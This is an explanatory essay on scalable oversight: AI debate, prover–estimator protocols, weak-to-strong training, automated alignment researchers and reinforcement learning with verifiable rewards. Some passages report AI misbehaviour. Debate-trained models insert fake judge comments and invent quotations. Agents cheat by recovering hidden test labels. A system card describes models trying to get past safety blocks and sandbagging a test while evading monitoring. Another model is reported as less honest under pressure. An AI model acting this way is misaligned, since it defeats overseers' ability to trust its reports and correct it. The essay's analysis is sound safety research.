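In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited 507 people for experiments on little-known scientific and technical subjects, such as mirror life. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended opposing statements, and each person judged a single debate. About half of the judges started with a false belief about the subject. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy made no significant difference. People can evidently correct their beliefs through debate, but guessing between two statements would already be right half the time. Combining several judges by weighted voting raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

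Debate's effect on the accuracy of AI judges depended on the model. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance. The accuracy of AI judges matters for training because people could judge only a tiny share of the debates that reinforcement learning requires.

### Arguments with a flaw nobody can find

In the debate about primes, Bob knew the correct count for every range. When the honest debater lacks such knowledge, a dishonest one can present a long argument that contains a mistake, arranged so that neither side can find it. Beth Barnes and Christiano discovered this in 2020 and called it the obfuscated arguments problem.

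*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) illustrates the problem of obfuscated arguments with the difference between testing whether a number is prime and finding its factors. Suppose Alice claims that a 600-digit number is prime, when it is actually the product of two 300-digit primes. She divides the possible divisors up to its square root into 1,000 ranges and claims, for each range, that it contains no divisor. Exactly one of these claims is false. Bob can quickly establish that the number isn't prime with the Miller–Rabin test. But nobody knows a fast way to factor such numbers, so neither Bob nor Alice can tell which claim is false. If Bob has to challenge one, he has a one in a thousand chance of picking the false one.

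Bob could tell the judge that one of the statements must be wrong, without saying which one. If the judge accepts this reply, a dishonest Bob can use it against any long, correct argument. If the judge rejects it, a dishonest Alice wins. In this example, Bob could explain the Miller–Rabin test instead. A long case for a transit design may have no such shortcut, even if Bob has good reason to think its conclusion is wrong.

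The problem limits amplification too. Suppose H wants to know whether the number is prime and asks 1,000 copies of the model to check one range each for divisors. Each copy can at best report that its range almost certainly contains none. Each report is reasonable, but H would be wrong to conclude that the number is prime. The model could have answered the original question, but it can't answer the 1,000 smaller ones H split it into. This is why Christiano came to think that the models' ability limits the size of the tree.

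In IDA by imitation, nobody in the team has a reason to obfuscate, but H could still choose a bad split by accident.

### Protocols with proofs

The 2018 result could also require the honest debater to carry out an exponential number of steps. For a question of size 100, that could mean 2¹⁰⁰ steps, a number with 31 digits. In a debate about a simulation with random events, a liar could also pick outcomes that are each plausible but lead to an extremely unlikely result.

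Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) solved both problems in theory in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*. In their protocols, the honest side can win with a polynomial number of steps, such as 100² = 10,000, even against a dishonest side that takes exponentially many. The protocols also cover AI systems whose behavior is partly random.

These proofs treat the task as an explicit computation that sometimes uses a person's judgment. The honest debater must be able to carry out this computation, so the proofs don't cover cases like the thousand ranges. As Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) point out in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, such analyses also define correctness by the human judgments. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover a person misjudging a step, which Ought's film-review judges often did.

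Prover–estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras introduced in 2025, deals with obfuscation by changing Bob's job. Alice, the prover, still splits the claim into parts. Bob, the estimator, now gives the probability that each part is true instead of having to find the false one. Alice then picks a part where Bob's estimate seems wrong, and the debate continues there.

With the thousand ranges, Alice no longer gains by hiding the flaw from both sides, because Bob can say that each statement is 99.9% likely to be true. He can still reject the whole claim, since he expects one of the thousand statements to be false. To win, Alice has to find an estimate that is badly wrong, but she doesn't know which statement is false either, and Bob's estimates for the other 999 are off by only one part in a thousand. If she obfuscates again at the next level, the error is at most one part in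 a million.

The same rule can also work against an honest Alice. Suppose her conclusion requires 1,000 statements to be true, and all of them are. If Bob rates each at 99.9% and treats them as independent, the conclusion gets a probability of only 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, and Alice may be unable to show that any single estimate is too low. The guarantee therefore covers only stable arguments, in which slightly changing the probabilities of the parts doesn't change the probability of the conclusion much. A conclusion that rests on the general tendency of 1,000 pieces of evidence can meet this condition, but a long chain of deductions often can't.

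According to *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026), the protocol's guarantees hold only on average over questions and rely on a weaker notion of equilibrium than earlier work did. The paper's new protocol is simpler to run, gives worst-case guarantees, and makes honesty the best strategy whatever the opponent does, but it still requires stable arguments.

### Training models to debate

A proof that honesty wins under perfect play doesn't show that training will produce honest models. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) took a first step by training models to win debates about long texts. Judges became more accurate as the debaters got better at winning. Training a single consultant to persuade the judge did not improve accuracy. But the experimenters assigned each debater a side, so the models never learned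 which answer to give.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind used debate to train the model that writes the answers. They gave competition-style mathematics problems to a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which wrote a solution as Alice and criticised it as Bob. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, voted eight times on whether Alice's final answer was correct. If six of the eight votes went to Alice, her reward was 0.75 and Bob's was 0.25. The researchers had the correct answers but used them only to measure the results.

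They also trained the model without Bob. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell. Alice learned to insert fake comments from the judge or Bob, and by 30% of the way through training, about 90% of the solutions contained them. The judge's responses shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

With Bob present, the judge stayed reliable for much longer and Alice's accuracy remained close to its peak. The peak was also slightly higher, at 74.7% with Bob compared with 72.6% without him. Training directly on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. The steadiness is more useful than the higher peak, because developers who don't know the correct answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked and so don't know when to stop training.

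In early trials, Bob won almost every debate by writing at great length, so the researchers limited its criticisms to 150 words. Bob still used bold type and emphatic language and complained about trivial ambiguities in the problems. When the researchers weakened the judge, Bob also invented quotations from Alice's solutions. Letting Alice reply made up for some of the damage. Kenton and colleagues expect debate training to produce models that exploit the judge unless developers restrict the players. In a concurrent experiment they discuss, the solutions became more accurate, but the critic learned to mislead the judge with spurious objections.

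In a companion post of the same name, Brown-Cohen and Kenton explain that they can tolerate a dishonest Bob because they keep only Alice's first answer and discard everything else. Bob can therefore behave like a defence lawyer who argues the case regardless of guilt. This aim is more modest than the one in 2018, when Irving and colleagues hoped that both sides would learn to tell the truth. The word limit that prevents Bob from overwhelming the judge may also prevent it from explaining a subtle flaw.

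Brown-Cohen and Kenton expect current models to judge the training of the next generation, while people design the rules and audit the results. This resembles IDA, where each model helps oversee the training of the next, except that H no longer takes part in each judgment. They add that debate gives an accurate signal only if both models are trying to win. Models that were already misaligned could cooperate to fool the judge.

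The experiment is the best evidence so far that debate can improve training, but mathematics is a favourable subject for it. Every problem had a definite answer, and the judge could solve about two-thirds of them without help. The transit planner's judge would have neither advantage. Debate also took longer to reach its peak, partly because only half of each batch trained Alice.

### From debate to a safety case

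At the UK AI Security Institute, where Irving had moved, Buhl and colleagues worked out what it would take to rely on debate. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) considers an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The paper's argument rests on four claims: the agent has become good at debate, being good at debate makes it mostly honest, it stays honest while in use, and the company can tolerate occasional errors.

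The proofs apply mainly to the second claim, and only if training finds the equilibrium they describe. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train models for prover–estimator debate and did not succeed. They used copies of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model as prover and estimator, with questions from QuALITY. Stronger models checked the final subclaims. The players learned to exploit the estimator's weaknesses or settled into debates that revealed nothing useful. Guan and Hou attribute the failure to a mismatch between the incentives in the theory and the way training changes a model, and argue that small size isn't the whole explanation. But they didn't test larger models, and a model that small may be unable to split a claim sensibly or estimate a probability, so the result is more a reason for caution about the first claim than a refutation of the second.

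Theorists have also begun to measure how much a judge must check in a debate. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) studies this quantity as "debate query complexity". In *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026) measured the resources needed for a related protocol that doesn't rely on an honest debater. One model performs a long computation that repeatedly consults an outside source of judgments, such as a person. It then has to convince a much weaker checker that the result is correct.

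The checker can save the model's state and return to it before each question, so the model has no memory of the other questions and can't adapt its answer to them. The method works for computations whose result stays the same when a small share of the outside judgments change. If the result is false, more than that share of the judgments the model relied on must be false too, and a random sample will probably include one. If the share is 5%, a sample of 60 would miss all the false judgments less than 5% of the time.

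In the experiment, the outside source was a digit classifier like the judge in the 2018 game. The checker queried the classifier about 76 times, even for computations that used it 67 million times. Checking was faster than redoing the computation only above about seven million calls, but at the largest size it took an eighth as long.

These savings depend on conditions that developers would have to enforce. A model that can store notes outside the saved state could use a record of earlier questions to cheat. The method also fails for a computation in which one wrong judgment changes the result, so it doesn't remove prover–estimator debate's difficulty with long chains of deduction.

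## How did weak-to-strong training change the question?

IDA, recursive reward modeling and debate all try to give a model a better teacher, and IDA's argument by induction depends on the teacher staying more capable than the model it trains. In weak-to-strong training, the teacher is less capable than the model. It labels examples as well as it can, and the model trains on those labels. The question becomes whether the model will learn the task the teacher intended or copy the teacher's mistakes as well.

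IDA as Christiano and colleagues described it starts with an untrained model, so the overseer has to supply both the task and the ability to do it. A large language model, by contrast, spends most of its training predicting text, and by the time anyone teaches it to be an assistant, it can already write code, translate and reason about what people want. If it can write a complicated program, it can probably also tell whether the program does what the user asked. The overseer only has to get the model to use that ability. For example, someone with poor French who grades twenty translations and gets four of the grades wrong can still make it clear to a fluent speaker that the job is to translate.

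Dung and Mai therefore count weak-to-strong training among the methods that are easy to add to the way developers already build models.

### Labels from a smaller model

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested the idea at OpenAI by letting a small model stand in for the person. Their procedure had three steps:

1. Train a small pretrained model on examples with correct labels. This is the teacher.
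2. Have the teacher label new examples, and train a larger pretrained model, the student, on those labels.
3. Train another copy of the larger model on correct labels. Its score is the ceiling, the best that the student could do with a perfect teacher.

They measured success as the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

Suppose the teacher gets 60% of the answers right, the student gets 78%, and the ceiling, a model trained on correct labels, gets 90%. The student has recovered (78 − 60) / (90 − 60) = 0.6 of the gap, so its PGR is 0.6. A PGR of 0 means the student is no better than its teacher, and 1 means the teacher's mistakes did no harm. A student with a respectable PGR can still make a lot of errors. This one is wrong on 22% of the questions, more than twice as often as the model trained on correct labels.

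### Language tasks, chess and reward modeling

All the models belonged to the GPT-4 family, and pretraining the largest took about ten million times as much computation as pretraining the smallest. Burns and colleagues tested them on 22 sets of yes-or-no questions about language, ethics and common sense. They also used chess puzzles, where the model had to find the best move, and the data used to train ChatGPT's reward models, where it had to predict which of two replies a person had preferred.

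| Task | PGR with plain training | Larger student, same teacher | What helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language questions | Over 20% even with very weak teachers, often over 50% for the largest students | PGR rises | Rewarding the student for confidence in its own answers |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest teachers, over 40% across some small gaps | PGR falls | Climbing through models of intermediate size |
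| Reward modeling | About 10%, almost never over 20% | PGR stays low | First training the student on the text of the replies |

Students beat their teachers in almost every combination, although the training rewarded them only for agreeing with the teacher. The result was weakest on reward modeling, the task closest to how developers align models. Burns and colleagues concluded that ordinary training on human feedback will probably scale poorly to superhuman models without further work. They didn't train a model to score well with these reward models, so their experiments don't show whether the reward models would stay accurate when a model is trained to exploit them.

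In chess, some students with very weak teachers did worse than the same model without any extra training, so a bad enough teacher can hide ability the student already had.

For reward modeling, PGR rose by roughly 10 to 20 points when the researchers first trained the student to predict the text of all the replies, without showing it which ones people preferred. PGR reached 30% to 40% when they also stopped training at the best point, but they needed the correct labels to find that point.

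### Letting the student disagree

With plain training, students agreed with their teachers more often than the teachers were right, so they must have copied some of the teachers' mistakes. When the gap between student and teacher was large, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the data.

Burns and colleagues countered this with an extra term in the quantity that training minimises, which they called an auxiliary confidence loss. For a yes-or-no question x, they used

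L = (1 − α)·CE(f(x), w(x)) + α·CE(f(x), f̂(x)).

Here f(x) is the student's probability of "yes", w(x) is the teacher's, and f̂(x) is the student's answer rounded to 1 or 0. CE, the cross-entropy, measures how badly one prediction fits another. The weight α starts at zero and rises over the first fifth of training, reaching 0.75 for the largest students, so that the student learns the task before its own answers start to affect training.

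The formula amounts to training the student on a weighted average of the two answers. Suppose the teacher puts the chance of "yes" at 30% and the student puts it at 80%. At the start, when α is 0, the student trains towards 30%. Once α has reached 0.75, it trains towards 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825, because the student's 80% is rounded up to 1. The teacher's lower estimate then has little effect.

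With the smallest teacher and the largest student, this extra term raised the median PGR on the language questions from about 25% to nearly 80%. GPT-4 trained by a GPT-2-level teacher performed about as well as GPT-3.5. For smaller students, the term made results slightly worse. It also relies on knowing roughly how many answers should be "yes", which Burns and colleagues consider practical only when there are few possible answers.

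Distillation by imitation treats any departure from the overseer's answers as an error, whereas the confidence loss encourages some departures. This helps when the student's answer is better. But on a question of values, such as how much a shorter journey for one neighbourhood is worth, a confident student's answer could replace the overseer's even when the overseer was right.

### Climbing through intermediate sizes

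One version of the experiment closely resembles IDA. The smallest model labels examples to train a slightly larger model, which labels new examples for the next size up, and so on to the largest. Burns and colleagues tried this on chess, with two intermediate sizes and 50,000 new puzzles at each step.

Smaller steps might help, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose the teacher solves 20% of the puzzles and the next three model sizes could reach 40%, 60% and 80% if trained on correct labels. If the teacher trains the largest model directly and recovers 5% of the gap between 20% and 80%, that model solves 23%. If each model instead trains the next size up and each step recovers 40% of its gap, the three models solve 28%, 41% and 56%.

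In the experiment, the intermediate steps improved the results, most of all for the largest students. They brought only small gains in early trials on the language questions and none in reward modeling, where large gaps hadn't hurt plain training. Burns and colleagues concluded that using intermediate steps won't be enough by itself to align models much smarter than their supervisors.

Each model in this chain is more capable than its teacher because it is larger and had more pretraining, whereas IDA has to produce the extra ability itself. The models never work together, so the chain tests whether a task can pass from model to model but doesn't test amplification.

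### Would it work with human overseers?

Christiano's worry that a model will learn to say what people find believable applies here, because training on human labels rewards a model for repeating people's mistakes. The main experiments are somewhat reassuring, because larger students copied fewer of their teachers' mistakes than smaller ones did. But human mistakes may be easier for a model to copy, because every language model trains on what people write, while those students had not been trained to predict small models.

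Burns and colleagues therefore made copying the teacher trivial. They added a remark to each question stating whether the teacher thought the answer was correct, then trained the student on the teacher's labels as before. With plain training, average PGR fell from around 0.2 to 0.002. With the confidence loss, it fell from around 0.8 to 0.046, though a few tasks still showed a real gain. I take this as the most damaging result in the paper, because a superhuman model that can easily guess its overseer's opinion may be closer to this case than to the main experiments.

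Human mistakes may also be of a different kind. Burns and colleagues tested whether the kind of mistake matters by keeping the share of wrong labels fixed and changing which labels were wrong, and the results varied enormously. Students could average out random mistakes and become far more accurate than their labels. When the mistakes followed a simple pattern, such as falling on the longest questions, students quickly learned the pattern. People who rate flattering answers too highly make a patterned mistake. Burns and colleagues suggested checking their results by having third-grade children supervise a strong model, but didn't run that test.

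Another response is to ask people only for judgments they can make reliably. Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, observe that a heart specialist who can't identify a disease can often say that it isn't a heart disease. Their method picks a specialist at random and asks whether the answer lies in that person's field. If a question has K possible answers, and a model avoids the ruled-out answer a share q of the time, its accuracy is

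(K − 1)q − (K − 2).

With four options and q = 0.9, the model's estimated accuracy is 70%. Calculating this doesn't require anyone to know the correct answers, but it assumes that the specialists don't rule them out by mistake.

Another objection is that the students may have already seen the answers. Online discussions cover many of the language questions, at least indirectly, and the largest models answered many of them well after seeing five examples. Knowledge that no human has written down might be much harder to draw out. In reply, Burns and colleagues used AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, to teach models that had learned from pictures without labels. The students recovered about half of the gap. This result addresses the concern about labels seen in pretraining, but recognising objects in photographs is still a task people can do and check.

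### Giving the student a better teacher

In weak-to-strong training, better teachers raised the share of the performance gap that students recovered (PGR) on both language and chess tasks, so it makes sense to strengthen the overseer first and let the student generalise from there.

In a post on combining the approaches, the researcher Ansh describes a hybrid of weak-to-strong training and IDA. A person splits a task among copies of a model, and a stronger model is trained to imitate the team. The stronger model may already be more capable than the whole team, which ordinary IDA tries to avoid. Ansh suggests adding noise to the team's answers, hoping the stronger model will learn something more robust than the team's habits. Burns and colleagues had tried adding random noise to their teachers' labels. Their students copied the teachers less closely but didn't become more accurate.

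Jan Leike, who worked on both recursive reward modeling and the 2023 experiments, lists other combinations in *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight*. One is to have people compare answers with AI help, then train the strongest available model on their verdicts to serve as the reward model. Another is to train that model on human verdicts from a few debates so that it can judge new ones. According to the course notes *Scalable Oversight and Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang and colleagues used debates to produce better weak labels and recovered more of the gap on language tasks.

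Leike's target is a model with up to 10,000 times the effective pretraining computation of a human-level one, a figure he calls an educated guess with sizeable error bars. He roughly estimates that plain weak-to-strong training might cover a factor of 10, and that another factor of 10 to 100 might come from judging being easier than doing. Assisted oversight would have to cover the remaining factor of 10 to 100.

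Even so, Leike is "not a fan" of relying on generalisation where nobody can check the result. A superhuman model would probably recognise those cases, and they are the natural moment for it to turn on its overseers. Leike would rather use weak-to-strong training as one of many consistency checks. Developers could compare a model's claims with those of a copy trained on human labels, or compare its answer to a whole question with its answers to the parts. Task decomposition then helps to catch lies, even if it never produces a training label, because a dishonest model would have to keep its answers consistent across every check.

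Ansh doubts that anyone can yet gain much confidence in weak-to-strong methods for models that are actively scheming. For models that aren't scheming, Ansh would train them in difficult fields where people can judge the work well, such as cryptography, and rely on what the models learn carrying over to alignment research.

### Why a student can outdo its teacher

Later theory explains part of the effect. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proves, under certain assumptions, that

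student's error ≤ teacher's error − disagreement between them.

If the teacher's error is 0.20 and the student's predictions differ from the teacher's by 0.05 on the same scale, the student's error is at most 0.15. A student that can copy its teacher perfectly doesn't improve on it, so results of this kind usually assume that the student can represent the correct answers but can't reproduce all of the teacher's mistakes. Its differences from the teacher then bring it closer to the truth.

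The paper's other bounds imply that the teacher has to be accurate and well calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches how often it is right, and that training shouldn't go on too long. EleutherAI makes a similar point in its follow-up work. The effect depends on the student not being too good at predicting the teacher's labels, which is what it is trained to do. Relying on this is a problem for a safety method, because more capable students are likely to predict those labels better.

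Dung and Mai also cite an explanation by Shin and colleagues based on the training examples. Some examples contain both a simple clue that the teacher recognises and a harder one that only the student can pick up. The teacher uses the simple clue to label these examples correctly. The student learns the harder clue from them and can then handle examples that lack the simple one.

### From the Superalignment team to automated researchers

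The 2023 experiments came from OpenAI's Superalignment team, which *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) had announced that July. Ilya Sutskever and Leike led the team, which aimed to solve the alignment of superhuman systems within four years. OpenAI promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. As in OpenAI's 2022 plan, an aligned model would do the research needed to align much smarter ones, which is IDA's idea of bootstrapping on a larger scale. OpenAI launched a $10 million grants program for work on superhuman alignment alongside the weak-to-strong paper. It dissolved the team in May 2024, after both leaders had left. Half a dozen sources told Fortune (2024) that the team had never received anything close to the promised 20%.

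Leike moved to Anthropic, where in 2026 a group including Leike tried the plan on weak-to-strong training itself. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave the problem to nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6. The agents had to find the best way for a model with half a billion parameters to teach one with 4 billion which of two chat replies people would prefer. They could propose ideas, run experiments and share their findings. Two of the human researchers had spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 within five days, for about $18,000.

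The methods transferred unevenly. According to Anthropic, the best one scored 0.94 on checking mathematics and 0.47 on checking code, while the runner-up scored 0.75 on mathematics and worsened performance on code. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, the gain was half a point, which could easily be chance. Anthropic calls this the agents' most effective method in its summary, but Wen and colleagues identify it as a method that had scored 0.78.

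That method corrects the teacher's labels before the student learns from them. It estimates how often the teacher is wrong on each kind of example and combines this with the untrained student's prediction. Suppose the student gives reply A an 80% chance of being better, while the teacher labels B as better and is right 60% of the time on such examples. The odds for A are then (0.8/0.2) × (0.4/0.6), or about 2.7 to 1, so the method favours A. If the student had given A only 55%, the odds would be about 0.8 to 1 and the method would keep the teacher's label. The predictions of Sonnet 4's base model were too weak to correct many labels. Wen and colleagues suspect that they elicited those predictions too crudely, by forcing a choice between two letters.

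The agents also cheated in ways none of the researchers had predicted. On math problems, one agent ignored the teacher after noticing that the most common answer was usually correct. On code, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked. Some recovered hidden test labels by changing one answer at a time and watching how the score changed. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified such entries.

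Even the honest methods depended on a score calculated from correct labels, and the agents could request that score as often as they liked. Weak-to-strong training is meant for tasks that have no such labels. The agents showed that a fast search can find good methods when an outside measure guides it, much as game results guided AlphaGo Zero. But a team working on superhuman tasks would have to trust that a method found elsewhere still works there, and the failure on Sonnet 4 is a reason to doubt that it would.

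A later study by an overlapping group also worked on problems that have such a measure. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents reduce ten known faults, including deception and flattery, in small models. The improvements carried over to a test the agents had never seen and to models up to 4.7 times larger. The agents' best methods beat experienced researchers' best ideas on all seven faults the researchers had worked on, though the researchers couldn't revise their ideas and the agents could try about 150 methods. Chen and colleagues caught and excluded cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 runs.

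## Are today's models trained by a similar loop?

The agents that worked on weak-to-strong training could test every idea against a score calculated from correct answers. Developers now train reasoning models on the same principle. These models write out a long chain of thought before they answer. The model attempts a problem several times, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the kinds of reasoning that led to correct answers more likely. The improved model then attempts more problems.

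Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes it as the dominant way to build reasoning models and agents. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says reinforcement learning became central to systems such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 partly because a computer can check the outcome of many reasoning tasks. The computer can compare the model's answer to a mathematics problem with the known answer, or run tests on the model's code. DeepSeek-R1's developers rewarded it for correct answers in the right format and needed no human preferences to teach it to reason.

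*K2-Think* (2025) describes a typical training run. The developers first trained the model on worked examples and then used RLVR on nearly 92,000 checkable problems in mathematics, code, science, logic, simulation and table reading.

### One round in numbers

Suppose a model has a 30% chance of solving each of 1,000 problems in one attempt. It makes eight attempts at every problem, or 8,000 in total, and about 2,400 of them are correct. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of the eight is correct is

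1 − 0.7⁸ ≈ 0.94,

so the checker finds a correct solution to about 942 of the problems. In IDA's terms, eight attempts and a checker make up the amplified system, which solves 94% of the problems where one attempt solves 30%. Training the model on the correct attempts is the distillation step. If the next model solves 45% in one attempt, eight attempts will solve over 99% of the same problems, and the developers will need harder ones.

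In practice, repeated attempts gain less than this, because some problems are harder for the model than others. If it has a 55% chance of solving each problem in one half of the set and a 5% chance on each of the rest, its average is still 30%, but eight attempts find a solution to only 67% of the problems. A model that always solves the same 300 problems and never the others gains nothing from trying again.

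Copying correct attempts is the simplest way to train on the results. Many developers, including those of K2-Think, use a method called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which also learns from the failures. GRPO scores each attempt against the others at the same problem:

advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards.

Suppose a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0. If three of eight attempts are correct, the average reward is 0.375 and the standard deviation is 0.48. Each correct attempt then has an advantage of about 1.29, and each wrong one about −0.77. Training makes the correct attempts more likely and the wrong ones less likely.

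When all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the problem. *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that successes are especially rare when a model has had no exposure to a subject or style of reasoning. Unlike repeated sampling, IDA lets H split a problem that the model never solves into parts that it can solve, and the combined answer gives the model something to learn from.

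The two methods also distill different things. In IDA, the new model learns to quickly give answers that took the team a long time. RLVR makes the model more likely to solve in one attempt a problem that used to take it up to eight, but that attempt may still contain thousands of words of reasoning. The model gets better at long reasoning and doesn't necessarily learn to answer without it.

### What the checker adds

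Christiano and colleagues put a person in the loop because they had no outside measure of a good answer. With an automatic checker, developers still choose the problems and write the tests, but nobody has to take part in individual attempts. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) can therefore describe data generation and training as a single loop.

The checker also stops wrong final answers from building up over the rounds, the problem that ended Zhang and Parkes's self-training runs, because a wrong answer earns no reward however confident the model becomes in it. But the checker protects only against errors in what it checks. A model that guesses among four options will be right a quarter of the time, and a check of the final answer rewards the faulty reasoning behind those correct guesses as much as a sound argument.

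Many tasks have no such checker. Developers can ask a person or another model to judge the attempts, but even a fairly good judge can let many wrong attempts into the training data. Suppose a judge accepts every correct attempt and one in ten wrong ones. In the example above, it accepts 2,400 correct attempts and 560 wrong ones, so 19% of the training data is wrong. On harder problems, where only 3% of attempts succeed, it accepts 240 correct attempts and 776 wrong ones, so 76% of the data is wrong. The share rises because the model produces more wrong attempts for each correct one, even though the judge's error rate is unchanged. An imperfect judge therefore does the most harm on the problems where the model has the most to learn. The model may also learn which mistakes the judge overlooks, as it can with any AI grader.

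*From Faithfulness to Correctness* (2025) finds that current reward methods work well in mathematics and coding but are hard to extend to complex, open-ended subjects. Planning a transit system is one such subject.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide* also reports that developers use human preferences to make models helpful, harmless and honest, and verifiable rewards to teach them new abilities. The part of training that most resembles IDA's loop is therefore the part that makes models more capable. The standard method for alignment is still to train models on people's comparisons of answers, which doesn't require amplification.

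### Who calls it IDA?

Deep Cogito trains its models with IDA, which it presented in April 2025 as an "alignment strategy". But its case for the method is about intelligence. It argues that a model can't easily surpass its teacher if it learns from people or a larger model, but can if it learns from its own extended thinking. In the release, Deep Cogito reported benchmarks of ability but no test of whether the models do what their overseers want. It also said it used the method in every subject, including those without checkable answers, but didn't explain how it decided which answers were better in those subjects.

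Three months later, Deep Cogito's *Cogito v2 Preview* (2025) introduced four models with up to 671 billion parameters and called the approach a new "scaling paradigm". Their training is closer to IDA's idea of distillation than RLVR is. Deep Cogito trained three of the models mainly to give directly the kind of answer they would otherwise reach by reasoning. It also gave the largest model a training signal for the reasoning itself, to discourage it from wandering until it found the answer. That model matched a version of DeepSeek-R1 while using reasoning chains 60% shorter. Deep Cogito says that building superintelligence will require reliable ways to supervise systems much smarter than people, but the results it reports are again about ability.

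In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Forethought, 2025), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord uses the name "iterated distillation and amplification" for a possible route to rapid AI progress. Developers would start with a model such as GPT-4o, let it reason at length, and train a second model to give the same answers without the reasoning. They would then repeat the process with the second model. Ord credits Christiano with discovering the idea "in the context of AI-safety", but his essay is about how far the loop could raise a model's abilities. He takes AlphaGo Zero as proof that such a loop can work, but is unsure whether it would work for language models. It might soon reach a plateau, need ever larger models to hold what the previous round had learned, or take years of engineering.

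Ord thought success would itself be a risk. A company could complete many rounds in private, so the public and governments might not know how capable its best model had become. He thought the process could count as recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up their own development.

Ord's later work suggests that the distillation half of the loop requires a lot of computation. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, he used benchmark results from OpenAI's reasoning models to compare two ways of improving performance. Matching the gain from 100 times more computation per answer typically took 10,000 times more computation for reinforcement learning. If the same relationship holds for smaller steps, matching the gain from 10 times more computation per answer would take 100 times more training computation. Ord expected such increases in training to become impractical soon,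 and most further gains from this kind of training to depend on longer reasoning. Amplification would then account for more of the improvement, and users would have to pay for the extra computation in every answer.

A fictional forecast of AI progress, published in 2025, also uses the name IDA for a method of making models more capable. In it, an imaginary company lets its model think longer, use tools and consult copies of itself, then trains the next model on the best results, and soon has a superhuman programmer. The company's safety team works on alignment separately, with other methods.

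### The comparison on three points

The table compares IDA as Christiano and colleagues designed it with the later loops.

| Loop | Is a person part of the amplified system? | Where does the measure of success come from? | Does the method check alignment between rounds? |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDA | Yes, H asks the subquestions and combines the replies | H's judgment in combining them | It needs to, through informed oversight, but nobody has shown how |
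| RLVR | No | A program that checks answers | No, developers test alignment separately |
| Deep Cogito's training | None described | Not specified for open-ended tasks | None reported |
| Ord's ladder | No | The amplified model's answers, preferably checked | Not part of the proposal |

The lack of a person in RLVR's training loop matters most on questions of value. The next model can learn from H's decisions how much a shorter journey for one neighbourhood is worth, but it can't learn this from a program that checks arithmetic. RLVR can make a model much better at forecasting passenger numbers without making it any more likely to use the forecasts as the city would want.

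Developers do check how alignment changes from one released model to the next. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In one test, a second model blocks a command as unsafe. At the highest reasoning setting, Sol tried to get around the block in 5% of runs and Astra in none. In another test, the model meets a barrier such as an access-denied error. Sol looked for a way past it in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. OpenAI wrote both tests after it finished training Astra, so Astra could not have trained on them.

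OpenAI also required Astra to pass an alignment evaluation before staff could use it internally. This partly answers Ord's worry about progress in private, since a check done only before public release would miss a model already helping to build its successor. OpenAI also addresses alignment during training. Its *Safety overview* (2026) mentions changes to how the company grades models during reinforcement learning, and the system card says that training penalises cheating and unauthorised actions when they come up in other tasks.

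Astra's ability to hide faults makes it harder to know whether a round of training preserved alignment. Astra is less likely than Sol to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning and better able to control what it writes there. When OpenAI pushed it to evade monitoring, Astra could deliberately do badly on a test without being caught. However, OpenAI found no sign that Astra misbehaves more often than Sol overall.

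Alignment can also get worse from one version to the next. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 was less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models, and more often went along with instructions to assert things it knew to be false. Comparing versions can catch a decline like this. But the argument by induction needs each model to keep the traits of the one before, and this finding shows that developers can't assume it will.

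### Is scalable oversight in use?

Developers use these tests to learn about a model after training it. IDA was meant to help people supervise the training itself, on work they couldn't judge alone. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) says there is no documented case of frontier laboratories using scalable oversight protocols in production, though it accepts that research on such protocols has made progress in limited settings.

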